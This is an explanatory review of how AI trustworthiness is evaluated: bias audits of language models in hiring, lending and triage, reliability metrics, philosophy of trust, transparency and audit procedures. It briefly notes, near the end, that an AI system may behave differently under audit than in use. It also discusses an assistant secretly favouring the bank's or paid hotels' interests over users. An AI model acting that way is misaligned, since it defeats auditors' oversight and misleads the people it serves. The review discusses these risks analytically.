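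The comparison was unfair because the highest and lowest of six numbers are usually further apart than two numbers from the same source. Adding another number can widen the range but never narrow it. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected values are:

range of six scores / difference between two scores = 2.534σ / 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

If σ is 4 points, then on average two runs of one prompt will differ by 4.5 points and six runs will span 10.1 points, or 2.25 times as much, even if all six use the same name. Dividing the draft's 2.4 by 2.25 leaves about 1.07, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing the span of six runs with the difference between two.

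Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model outputs yes at random 10% of the time, two decisions will differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Six decisions will not all match with probability 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ = 0.47, which is 2.6 times as high. Chance produces some of the low impact ratios in New York's hiring audits for a similar reason.

Morla and colleagues corrected the ratio by comparing the spread of six scores with the spread that noise alone would produce in six scores. To estimate the noise, they repeated each request two or three times and measured the variation separately for each profile. They calculated both ratios for 40 combinations of model, domain, prompt and set of profiles. The old ratio was above 1 in 32 of them, and the corrected ratio in only 10. The correction is the study's most secure result because it follows from probability theory and does not depend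 on which models they tested.

### A test for a consistent order

The spread shows how far apart the six scores are, but not whether the same group consistently scores lowest. To check this, Morla and colleagues used a randomisation test that works like Atif and Giudici's permutation test for lending models. They averaged each group's scores over all the profiles and took the gap between the highest and lowest averages. They then shuffled the group labels among the six scores within each profile 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a gap as large.

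The score spread would not work in this test, because shuffling the labels leaves each profile's highest and lowest scores unchanged. The spread and the group averages can also disagree. If white men score two points lower on every profile and the noise is several points, the spread will hardly change, but the group averages will show the difference. If a different group comes last on each profile, the spread may be wide while the averages stay close.

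### Results in hiring, lending and triage

The main analysis covers 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. Its four models made 7,909 decisions in total. Three of the models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) come from Anthropic, and the fourth is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

| | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Models | 4 | 2 | 2 |
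| Combinations tested | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Combinations with a consistent order of groups | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest flip rate | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| Lowest impact ratio | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Haiku's score spread, averaged over the prompts | 12.1 points | 0.73 tiers | 0.70 levels |
| Llama's score spread, averaged over the prompts | 1.4 points | 0.30 tiers | 0.09 levels |

The four consistent results came from Sonnet with the direct and panel prompts, Fable with the panel prompt and Llama with the direct prompt. In all four, white male names had the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on the 100-point scale. The group effect's standard deviation was only 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise between identical requests.

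These differences are small, but they can matter near a cut-off. With the direct prompt, Sonnet advanced 50% of the white male applicants and 65% of the Black female applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.77. This was the only one of the 34 combinations with a ratio below four-fifths.

White male names came last in both the original 12 hiring profiles and the 12 added later, which would happen by chance about one time in 36. This direction is unusual for this type of audit, and Morla and colleagues do not explain it. But one combination that narrowly missed significance put Black male names last, with a larger gap than in any of the four significant ones. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

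Two other combinations, both from Llama, had spreads clearly wider than the noise. The spread was 1.89 times as wide as the noise in hiring with the reasoning prompt, and 2.40 times as wide in lending with the information-request prompt. Neither combination showed a consistent order of groups. Llama nearly always repeats its answers exactly, so the noise in the denominator is tiny and the ratios are unstable, with an interval for the lending result that runs from 1.22 to 13.83.

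In lending and triage, Haiku's spreads were 0.68 to 0.84 times those expected from noise alone, so there is no sign that the names mattered. These results don't show that language models are biased in hiring but not in lending, because the hiring test had twice as many profiles, and none of its four effects was significant with the original 12 alone. With 12 profiles and three repeats, the test would detect a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group's scores 92% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 48%. Sonnet and Fable, which produced three of the four effects, also have no complete results outside hiring.

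Haiku also had little room to discriminate in the loan and triage decisions, because it approved 94% of the borderline loan applications and escalated only 19% of the borderline patients. The study's best evidence against a large effect in lending comes from Llama, which approved 56% of the same borderline loans. A name could easily have changed those decisions, but Llama still showed no consistent order.

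### What the names and profiles can show

Because only the name changes, the comparison within each profile is strong, but the names suggest more than race and gender. Morla and colleagues asked ten people what the names suggested to them. All ten recognised the intended race every time, but they associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings and never did so for white names. They took 95% of the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad. A difference in scores could therefore be a reaction to class or immigration status.

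The profiles are simpler than real cases. An underwriter who reviewed the loan profiles rated them realistic but gave them only 2.9 out of 5 for containing enough information. A clinician objected that triage decides how soon to see patients and does not reject them, so a yes-or-no decision does not fit the domain. The paper also describes triage level 5 as the most urgent, while its prompt defined level 1 as the most urgent. This mix-up does not affect the spread, but it could mislead readers about which group the models treated as more urgent.

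Only Haiku and Llama were tested in all three domains, which is too few models to show whether rankings hold across domains. Llama has the smaller average spread in every domain, but this doesn't show that it is fairer. The ranking stays the same because it mainly reflects how much each model's scores vary when the same request is repeated. Llama returned the same score on 97% of repeated requests, and Haiku on only 35%.

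Morla and colleagues do not average results from the three domains into one score, because a point on an applicant's rating, an interest-rate tier and an urgency level do not represent the same harm. They also warn that passing their test is not evidence of legal compliance.

### Whether rankings carry over

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a system's rank on a trust metric in one of these three domains predicts its rank in the others. Two studies come close but cover other sets of domains. Their published scores are enough to calculate rank correlations.

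In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models from 2024 and 2025 on twelve datasets to see whether bias in one domain predicts bias in another. They converted each result to a fairness score from 0 to 1 and concluded that bias does not transfer predictably between domains. But they used different metrics for different datasets, so a change in the models' ranking from one domain to another might come from the metric instead of the domain.

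In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) showed eight models photographs of faces with questions about hiring, law and healthcare, and used the same metrics in all three domains. An answer counts as sound if it follows the evidence in the question, or if the model answers "Cannot tell" when the question can't be answered from a face. They also had another language model judge how many free-text answers were biased.

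In the table, 1 means that the models rank in the same order in both domains, 0 means no relation and −1 means a reversed order. With only eight models, a figure between about −0.74 and 0.74 could easily be due to chance.

| Study | Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mekky and colleagues | Gaps between groups in medical questions and in recruitment | 0.90 |
| Mekky and colleagues | Effect of misleading cues in medical questions, and gaps between groups in recruitment | 0.38 |
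| Mekky and colleagues | Fairness in human rights cases and in recruitment | −0.92 |
| Khazaie and colleagues | Sound answers in healthcare and in hiring | 0.86 |
| Khazaie and colleagues | Sound answers in law and in hiring | 0.60 |
| Khazaie and colleagues | Biased free text in healthcare and in hiring | 0.40 |
| Khazaie and colleagues | Biased free text in law and in hiring | 0.88 |

The first row suggests that rankings can carry over between medicine and recruitment when the metrics are similar. One medical dataset has a correlation of 0.90 with recruitment but only 0.32 with the other medical dataset. What a test measures may therefore matter more than its domain.

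The ranking is reversed in human rights cases because the three small Llama models, which were the fairest there, also classified the cases worst. Their accuracy scores (F1) were 12% to 25%, against 46% to 60% for the commercial models. A model that does badly for everyone has little room to do worse for one group. Khazaie and colleagues found a similar case in a different Llama model, which had the smallest gap between groups in how often it drew unsupported conclusions from faces, but drew them 99% of the time.

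The same metric can measure different abilities in different domains. Of the 21 hiring questions used by Khazaie and colleagues, 15 state the relevant evidence, such as that a candidate is qualified, and a sound answer only has to follow it. In 15 of the 17 legal and healthcare questions, the sound answer is "Cannot tell". GPT-5.2 ranked sixth of eight for soundness in hiring and first in law. The score therefore clearly lacks measurement invariance, since it mostly rewards following instructions in hiring and admitting ignorance in law and healthcare.

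The correlations are still useful for ruling out bad models. The same two models had the lowest soundness in all three domains, so a hospital could reasonably treat a very poor result in hiring as a warning. But it could not rely on a good result, because InternVL3 had the second-lowest rate of biased free text in hiring and the highest in healthcare.

Mekky and colleagues also combined their twelve scores into one, giving triple weight to domains such as medicine and recruitment, and reported that this substantially changed the ranking of models. But their published "unweighted" scores match the results of a single chatbot dataset, not the average of all twelve. The actual averages are within about three points of the weighted scores, and the weighting only makes two pairs of adjacent models swap places. The error is easy to find because the paper gives the individual scores as well as the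 composite.

### Dependability on two kinds of task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured dependability instead of fairness. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of research tasks involving web searches and files, and on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service. Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They avoid the word "trustworthiness" because it usually also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

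Their main consistency metric is separate from accuracy. Each model attempts every task five times, and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is the average over all tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, but only 0.04 if the agent succeeds three times out of five. An agent that reliably fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one whose failures are unpredictable, because people can take over those tasks.

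Models often improved on one benchmark but not the other. Recent models are better at giving higher confidence to the customer-service tasks they will get right, but on GAIA this ability has hardly improved, and it has worsened in some models. Rewording the instructions did little harm to most leading models in customer service but caused large drops for several on GAIA. Average confidence moved closer to average success on both benchmarks.

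Customer service tasks allow only a limited set of actions, which may make good behaviour easier to repeat. The software around the models also differed between the benchmarks, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. Neither benchmark involves medicine, lending or hiring, but an employer whose agent handles routine enquiries dependably should test it again before letting it research candidates.

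### Whether a larger disparity matters more

Ranking domains by the size of a disparity assumes that larger disparities deserve more attention. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption with 500 American adults in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. The language model GPT-5.4 played 20 invented characters from each of several groups, defined by race, gender or political views. Each character chose between two actions in an everyday situation, for example whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The disparity is the share of characters choosing an action in the highest group minus the share in the lowest.

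The researchers collected 506 situations with a statistically significant disparity, spread over all 17 categories in a US government survey of how people spend their time. They rewrote and retried situations that showed no disparity, so the total can't be used to estimate how common such bias is. Participants saw pairs drawn from 306 of the situations and chose which one in each pair deserved review more urgently, making 8,010 choices.

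The size of the disparity weakly predicted these priorities for political views (a correlation of 0.26), but not for race (0.04) or gender (0.06). The category of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation. Participants gave more priority to situations with high stakes and to those where every character in a group made the same choice.

People may consider the size of the gap despite the near-zero correlations. When different participants saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, and such noisy judgments weaken any correlation. Still, the study gives regulators little support for ranking problems by the size of the gap alone.

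Asking the public instead has its own problems. In one situation, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. When many people share a stereotype, they may not see anything that needs review. In another situation, every non-binary character chose to make its own name tag instead of taking a printed one, and participants ranked this situation 276th out of 306. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend including the groups concerned and recording disagreements alongside any ranking.

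## Trust judgements that no metric evaluates

The studies of language models compared decisions that researchers could see. To decide whom to trust, people must also judge things that nobody can see, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan or whether the bank meant well when it designed its model. Somebody could collect or release the missing evidence for some of these judgements, but people would still disagree about others even if every record were public.

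### Why evaluation fails

| Obstacle | Example | Would better data or access help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody observes the outcome | Lending: whether a refused applicant would have repaid | Partly, for groups of applicants |
| People dispute the concept | Medicine: whether a model allocates intensive-care beds fairly | No, though data can show what each definition implies |
| The judgement concerns motives | Lending: whether a bank's AI assistant serves the borrower or the bank | Partly, by revealing incentives |
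| The judgement rests on expertise | Medicine: whether a paediatrician is right that a baby looks ill | Often, if somebody records the results |
| Somebody withholds the evidence | Hiring: whether a vendor's tool picks good employees, when the vendor has checked but won't say | Yes |

A bank that approves 700 of 1,000 applicants learns how many of the 700 default, but any number of the 300 it refused might have repaid. Some may have borrowed elsewhere, and their repayments are a clue, but other lenders will have accepted the safer ones. The bank could learn more by lending to 60 of the 300, chosen at random. If 42 of them repay, the best estimate is that 70% of the refused applicants would have repaid, or roughly 180 to 240 people after allowing for chance. The bank would take on 18 defaults, and it still wouldn't know what any applicant it still refused would have done. An employer could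 hire some rejected applicants in the same way, at greater expense. A hospital could hardly withhold antibiotics from random patients with signs of sepsis to see who recovered without them.

Two models with perfect forecasts can still give an intensive-care bed to different patients, and no experiment would settle which choice is right. Suppose one bed is free. Patient A has a 20% chance of surviving without it and a 50% chance with it, while patient B's chances are 60% and 95%. A model that prioritises the patient in greatest danger gives the bed to A. A model that maximises the expected number of survivors gives it to B, because the bed raises B's chance of survival by 35 percentage points and A's by 30.

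Motives are hard to infer from behaviour because good and bad motives often lead to the same action. Suppose an assistant recommends the bank's most profitable loan to all 100 customers who ask, and that loan is the best one for 80 of them. An outsider can't tell from those 80 recommendations whose interests the assistant serves, and should look at the other 20. But even if the assistant had recommended a cheaper loan to all 20, the bank might have designed it that way only because a regulator was watching. Contracts and bonus schemes can show what the bank stands to gain, which is useful but indirect evidence of its motives. US fair-lending enforcement now depends heavily on judgements about motive, because the test under the new federal rule is whether the lender intended to discriminate.

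Expert judgement can also be hard for outsiders to assess. Nguyen writes in *Transparency is Surveillance* that a skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin tone, movement and eye contact that it needs urgent attention, though she may be unable to put her reasoning into words. Even when experts can explain their reasoning in full, as a statistician can, it may take another expert to assess it. An outsider can still check the paediatrician's record if the hospital notes which babies she worried about and which turned out to be ill.

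Withheld evidence is the easiest of the five obstacles to remove. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) accepts that AI developers have good reasons to keep some information private, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help people misuse a system. Developers can also use these reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor with secure access could examine the hiring vendor's study without publishing it.

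Many judgements face several of these obstacles at once. When a recruiter decides that an applicant "would not fit the team", people may disagree about what fitting in means, nobody will see how the applicant would have done in the job, and the recruiter may be prejudiced. The employer may also keep the interview notes secret, but releasing them would remove only that obstacle.

### What institutions do with such judgements

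An institution that has to report something checkable may leave out judgements that can't be checked. Nguyen takes an example from Theodore Porter's history of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other public works. For over a century the Corps weighed competing values in words. Then Congress began to oversee it directly and accused it of favouring some places over others, and the Corps turned to cost-benefit analysis to defend itself. The figures were much easier to audit, but values nobody could express in money tended to disappear from the decision. Leaving judgements out does the least harm when the report lists them, as NIST recommends for characteristics an organisation cannot measure.

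More often, institutions use a proxy. This gives them a number they can compare, but people may start working towards the number. Nguyen describes Sally Engle Merry's study of the US State Department's reports on human trafficking, which judged countries' progress against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing. A hiring tool that learns from managers' ratings has a similar flaw, because an employer can raise its hires' ratings by choosing people its managers already like.

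Evidence of process is a third option. An employer can't prove that its idea of a good employee is right, but it can show that it consulted applicants, tested alternatives and gave rejected people a way to appeal. This evidence is available before outcomes are, and it suits disputed concepts because people who disagree about the answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one. But a careful process can produce a bad result, as the VDE grades for fairness metrics showed. Brundage and colleagues note a similar limit for red teams, groups that try to break a system as an attacker would. Having a red team makes a company more trustworthy only if the company can show that it uses effective methods.

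Institutions can also hand the judgement to a trusted expert. This is the natural response when outsiders lack the expertise to judge, and the best one when evidence is withheld. But the public then has to trust the expert. Regulators may come to favour the companies they oversee, especially if they hope to work for them later, and an auditor paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient. If the public demands that the regulator justify every decision in simple terms, the original problem arises again with the regulator.

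Nguyen finds some hope in an idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. Most people can't assess theoretical physicists, but they can see that bridges stay up. The engineers who build bridges trust certain materials scientists, who trust certain applied physicists, who trust the theorists. Each group knows enough about the next to judge it. Similarly, a patient might trust a surgeon with good results, who trusts the hospital's statistician, who has checked a prediction model. The patient still depends on every link in this chain.

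Finally, an institution can restrict what the system does, so that less depends on the trust judgement. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling et al., 2024) suggests that assistants acting on a user's behalf could pause regularly for the user to approve the next steps, or be barred from certain actions. A bank could let its model approve loans but never refuse them. This would limit the damage if the model is wrong about who will not repay, but loan officers would then make all the refusals, and the bank still would not learn whether those applicants would have repaid. Restrictions can also deprive people of the benefits of a good system.

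The response to a judgement that no metric evaluates should depend on why evaluation fails. A bank that only lacks data on refused applicants could run a small lending experiment, so it has little excuse for relying on a proxy permanently. If people dispute the concept itself, more careful measurement can't settle the dispute, so the institution should publish its definition and let those affected challenge it. Restrictions make most sense when motives are in doubt. For example, a rule against paying for prominence in an assistant's recommendations works whatever the bank's intentions.

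### Limiting trust claims to what evidence can test

Brundage and colleagues want developers to replace vague promises with verifiable claims. These are falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely they are to be true, even if they can't be certain. For example, an inspector could disprove "We delete applicants' interview videos within 30 days" by finding an older video, whereas "We act in society's interests" is usually too vague to test.

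Brundage and colleagues call parties trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if they routinely provide enough evidence for their claims. Such evidence lets people affected by a system hold its developer to a precise promise. Competitors also have less reason to cut corners if they can check that others are not doing so. The researchers compare this with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, institutions and engineering behind them, not because of the manufacturers' advertising.

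In their view, trustworthiness also depends on a developer's values, on whether the developer involves the communities it affects, and on what people can do if its actions harm them. They write that "Not all important claims admit verification". A vendor could therefore make only verifiable promises, keep them all, and still sell a hiring tool that nobody should use, by choosing promises that are easy to keep and saying nothing about whether the tool picks good employees.

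However, the definition covers more than metrics. Brundage and colleagues treat incentives as evidence of how a company will behave, so a legally binding commitment to share profits can support a claim about its intentions. Lenders can also estimate the share of refused applicants who would have repaid by approving some of them at random. It is sensible to let companies advertise only verifiable claims, but regulators and the public should not have to limit their questions to what can be verified.

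### Whether machines can be trustworthy

Brundage and colleagues take no position on what trust is. Among philosophers, some think it makes no sense to trust a machine at all. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, who reject this conclusion, set out the argument for it as follows:

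1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations to the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The conclusion is that the words "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" do not apply to AI systems, just as colour words do not apply to numbers. Mark Ryan defended a well-known version of this argument in 2020. According to Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Ryan considers three theories of trust. One requires goodwill and another requires moral responsibility, and AI has neither. The third requires only a calculation that the other party will perform. AI can meet that requirement, but Ryan thinks this is mere reliance. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

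In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Al (2023) argues that the function of trust is to help people cope with being vulnerable, and that this requires the trusted party to be able to respond to being trusted. For example, a friend who knows that someone is counting on her has an extra reason to turn up. Al argues that animals and institutions might be able to respond in this way, but that narrow AI systems, which are built for limited tasks, cannot. Al therefore wants people to trust those who can respond to trust and take responsibility.

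Freiman warns that continuing to use the word may lead people to assign responsibility to software that cannot bear it. A refused borrower who hears that "the model decided" may not think to blame the bank that chose the model, set its threshold and profits from it. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, whatever trust really is.

Zanotti and colleagues reply that the word is useful because "reliable" leaves out too much. Their example is software that detects skin cancer as accurately as doctors in tests. It may do much worse on patients with dark skin if few of them appear in the training images, and it may be impossible to explain a diagnosis or to say who is responsible for a wrong one. They think that trust in people and trust in AI are separate notions with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both matter when people are vulnerable and unsure what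 will happen. The extra element might be goodwill in the case of people, while for AI it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

This makes the notion usable, but it doesn't refute Ryan, who could accept every requirement and call the result "reliable, fair and transparent AI". The choice of name would change little in the work of an assessor, who could measure the software's accuracy on dark skin either way.

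Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, go further and apply the same theory to people and machines. They define being trustworthy as being disposed to meet one's obligations. On their account, a machine has obligations in a thin sense because it has a function, just as a heart ought to pump blood, and to do so in the right way under normal conditions. An AI system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to do what its function requires, in the way its designers intended. Kelp and Simion argue that we need a theory under which today's AI can be trustworthy, because some systems diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients will suffer if nobody trusts those systems.

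Fei Song, a critic of Kelp and Simion, applies the usual test of betrayal and finds it odd to say that a machine betrayed someone. Kelp and Simion answer with a case from Katherine Hawley. If a colleague brings spare sandwiches every day, others may predict that he will do so tomorrow, but they aren't entitled to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he never owed them any. On this view, betrayal requires an expectation based on a norm, and an AI system's function supplies such a norm. Kelp and Simion add that people ordinarily speak of trusting a well-maintained car, so anyone who rejects such talk has to explain why it is mistaken.

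J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise the more serious problem that YouTube's recommendation system, which exists to keep people watching, might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, much as a gangster who carries out orders is a trustworthy gang member. They say the harm is a reason to modify the system or not to use it, but does not affect its trustworthiness.

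Their answer is consistent, but it makes "trustworthy" mean much less than most of the public would assume. A credit model designed to maximise profit could be fully trustworthy at that task even if it rejected thousands of people who would have repaid. Anyone who calls a model trustworthy in this sense needs to name the task, as the contract account also requires, and somebody still has to judge whether the task is worth doing.

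### Trust in the organisation behind the system

If software has no goodwill, perhaps people should ask about the goodwill of those who make it. Song proposes that we can trust a network of people and machines if the people are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine works. For example, well-meaning recruiters with accurate software could still turn away capable mothers if the firm counts unbroken employment as a qualification. Somebody therefore has to check the network's results as well as its people and machines.

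Manzini and colleagues consider trust in both an AI assistant and its developer, asking whether each is competent and aligned with the user's interests and values. An assistant may be very good at booking holidays, for example, but favour hotels that have paid for preferential treatment. Users can rarely discover this themselves, so Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and outside oversight. They caution that such evidence can indicate trustworthiness but not fully prove it, since an assistant with some autonomy will always be somewhat unpredictable.

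This is the most practical of the philosophical positions because it gives an assessor somewhere to look for evidence about motives. It also fits how people deal with large institutions. A patient seldom knows a hospital doctor's motives, but licences, professional norms and the law give the patient grounds for what some philosophers call confidence rather than trust. All six authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind, which develop AI assistants, but their conclusion is not flattering to developers.

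Like the contract account, the proposal fits users better than the people a system is used on. A hiring screening tool may serve the employer's interests perfectly without serving the applicant's at all, so applicants have to depend mainly on outside oversight.

### How checking changes what people do

Several writers argue that demanding incomplete evidence can do harm, because people change their behaviour when they know that others will check it. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made this argument about institutions in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can seldom examine all of an organisation's work, so they examine its internal controls. Power described two ways organisations may react. Some set up a compliance office that satisfies the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, the audit's requirements come to determine how people work, and staff begin to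 do the work that is easiest to document.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill said in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that people may "massage the truth" when they know the public will read everything they write. In one of her examples, employers who expect others to see their references may write bland ones that are of no use to the next employer. Openness can then leave people with less evidence for deciding whom to trust.

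Nguyen develops O'Neill's argument and thinks that the damage goes beyond false or empty explanations:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of the experts' real reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can understand.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The distortion can take three forms. A doctor might act on trained instinct and then record a different reason that fits the official criteria. If somebody can check her records, she may choose only treatments for which she can give an acceptable reason. In the worst case, she adopts the official criteria as her own goals and stops using her judgement. Nguyen cites research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on US law schools. When a magazine began to rank the schools, administrators at first balanced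 their rank against other values. Within a decade, most of them seemed to treat it as their main goal.

The same could happen with an AI system. If a hospital makes nurses justify every override of a triage model but never asks why they accepted a score, a nurse who senses that the model is wrong has a reason to stay silent. A low override rate would then be poor evidence that the model is good. A fairer rule would require nurses to give reasons for a random sample of both overrides and acceptances.

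Nguyen relies on case studies chosen to show transparency at its most intrusive. They establish that these distortions happen, but not how often, or whether they usually outweigh the errors and corruption that transparency prevents. Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency, but calls it "rough medicine" that is justified where the stakes are high and corruption is likely.

The argument also applies less to the developers of AI systems than to the doctors who use them. Nguyen supports transparency for COMPAS, the criminal risk score. Data on defendants' social and economic status would make its predictions more accurate, but would tend to lengthen poorer people's sentences. Machine learning experts have no special expertise in judging whether that is fair. Patients also know more than their doctors about what they want from treatment. When the people affected know some of what a judgement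 depends on, asking experts to answer to them improves it.

But publishing information doesn't ensure that anybody can use it. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that publishing details of an algorithm, or telling people what would have changed its decision, can leave them dependent on AI experts. New York's hiring audits support this, since few job applicants could have found the errors that researchers found in them.

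### What unexamined judgement hides

Expert judgement can be badly wrong when nobody checks it, which is a problem for critics of auditing. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, giving each a name that suggested a white or a Black applicant. Employers responded to about 9.7% of the résumés with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names. Each recruiter could probably have given a plausible reason for any single rejection, and the pattern appeared only when the researchers counted the responses.

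Experts also make mistakes when they aren't prejudiced. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and behaviour with those of statistical rules. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only a few studies. The paediatrician's confidence and long training are therefore not enough to justify exempting her from checks. The review doesn't show that a rule should replace her, since she may notice something that no rule takes as an input.

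Nguyen acknowledges that bias and expertise both operate through intuitive judgements that people can't fully explain. Asking people for explanations therefore suppresses both, and it may not even expose the bias. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to deposits in a particular region, describe her training and cite her past accuracy. But human minds are opaque too, and neither she nor anyone else can be sure that these were the only factors that influenced her.

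Peters uses the example to argue that people shouldn't demand a complete account of an AI system's reasoning before they trust its developers, because no human expert could meet that standard. This is a fair objection to a double standard, but it doesn't show that the explanations available today from AI systems or human experts are good enough. The neuroradiologist's past accuracy is also a different kind of evidence from her explanation, because outsiders can check it without understanding how she reads a scan.

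Checking results is therefore often better than demanding reasons. Nguyen agrees that it leaves experts more freedom, but warns that it works only if non-experts can recognise a good result. Non-experts can tell whether a patient developed sepsis or a borrower defaulted, so there is little excuse for not measuring doctors' and loan officers' judgements in such cases. A good teacher or manager is much harder to recognise, and a crude measure of performance could lead an employer to hire the wrong people.

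Nguyen's warning therefore applies most strongly to hiring, which also provides some of the clearest evidence of discrimination. But an outsider can test whether the same résumé does worse under a different name without knowing what makes a good manager. An employer could let staff who know the job judge merit and still let an outsider run that test on them and on any software they use.

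## How an audit tests a trust claim

An outsider can test an employer's claim that its screening software treats men and women alike, but must first decide what would count as failure and obtain the evidence. Financial auditors have long had a procedure for this. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) adapt it to AI and call it a "criterion audit". All six authors worked for BABL AI, a company that has used the procedure for hiring audits in New York since 2022, so they know its practical problems but also gain if more people adopt it.

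### The claim and the criteria

In a criterion audit, an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor first breaks the requirements down into criteria. The system must meet every criterion, and each must be specific enough for the auditor to determine from evidence whether it is met. The criteria are public, so readers of the report can see what the auditor looked for.

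Lam and colleagues derived 14 criteria for New York's hiring law. Eight concern the impact ratio and require the employer, for example, to define the tool, describe the data and state what counts as a positive outcome. Three require someone in the organisation to be responsible for the risk of bias, with defined duties and evidence that they have carried them out. The last three require an assessment that identifies and evaluates risks related to bias.

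The law explicitly requires only the calculation. Lam and colleagues added the other six criteria because they doubt that anyone can rely on a ratio without knowing how the employer decided what to measure. For example, if the risk assessment notes that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether the employer's metric accounts for this, since a small difference in scores could decide who appears on that page.

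Clear criteria can still be too weak. The criterion on impact ratios, like the law, sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.50 could meet it. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of this kind depends on the quality of the law or standard it is based on.

### The scope

The auditor next uses a questionnaire or interviews to find out what the system consists of and how people use it. A mistake here can make an accurate audit misleading. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four such mistakes. (Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims.) Their subject is companies that develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, but the same things can go wrong in hiring or medicine:

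- The auditor examines a vendor's best-known product, while the hospital uses a customised version.
- The settings change after the audit. A hospital that lowers its alert threshold is no longer running the system that the auditor tested, even if the model is the same.
- Each component works alone, but the combination fails. A program that extracts dates from résumés may make rare mistakes that a ranking model then treats as gaps in employment.
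- The auditor checks the security of the public website but not of the server where the vendor stores applicants' files.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole company. That makes sense for a developer with millions of users, but most buyers of a hiring tool couldn't afford it. A cheaper precaution is to state in the audit report which version, settings and users the findings cover.

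### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | How this version responds to inputs the auditor chooses, such as the same résumé under two names | Why it responds that way, and what recruiters do with the scores |
| Training data and logs | Which groups the data omit, and how the system has treated real applicants | How it would treat other applicants, and whether the logs are complete |
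| Model internals | How the model is built and, as far as current methods allow, how it produces its outputs | What the developers intended, and how people use the outputs |
| The organisation's records and staff | Who approved the system, what problems they knew about, and whether staff follow the written policy | How the system behaves |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model. Access to the training data is not enough, because the same data can produce many different models, depending on how the developer trains them. Two such models may be equally accurate but differ in fairness. An auditor who knows only the training procedure, or only the model's design without its final parameters, faces the same uncertainty.

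Queries also reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on competing products. Testing human recruiters this way would take up much of their time, and they could hide their real preferences. Cen and Alur write that the results for software are guaranteed to reflect how it would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because an AI system may behave differently under audit than in use.

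An audit needs other evidence when the question is what the developers knew or intended. Around 2017, Facebook began weighting emoji reactions five times as heavily as "likes" when it ranked posts. Its data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. According to Cen and Alur, the company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have asked the company much earlier to justify it.

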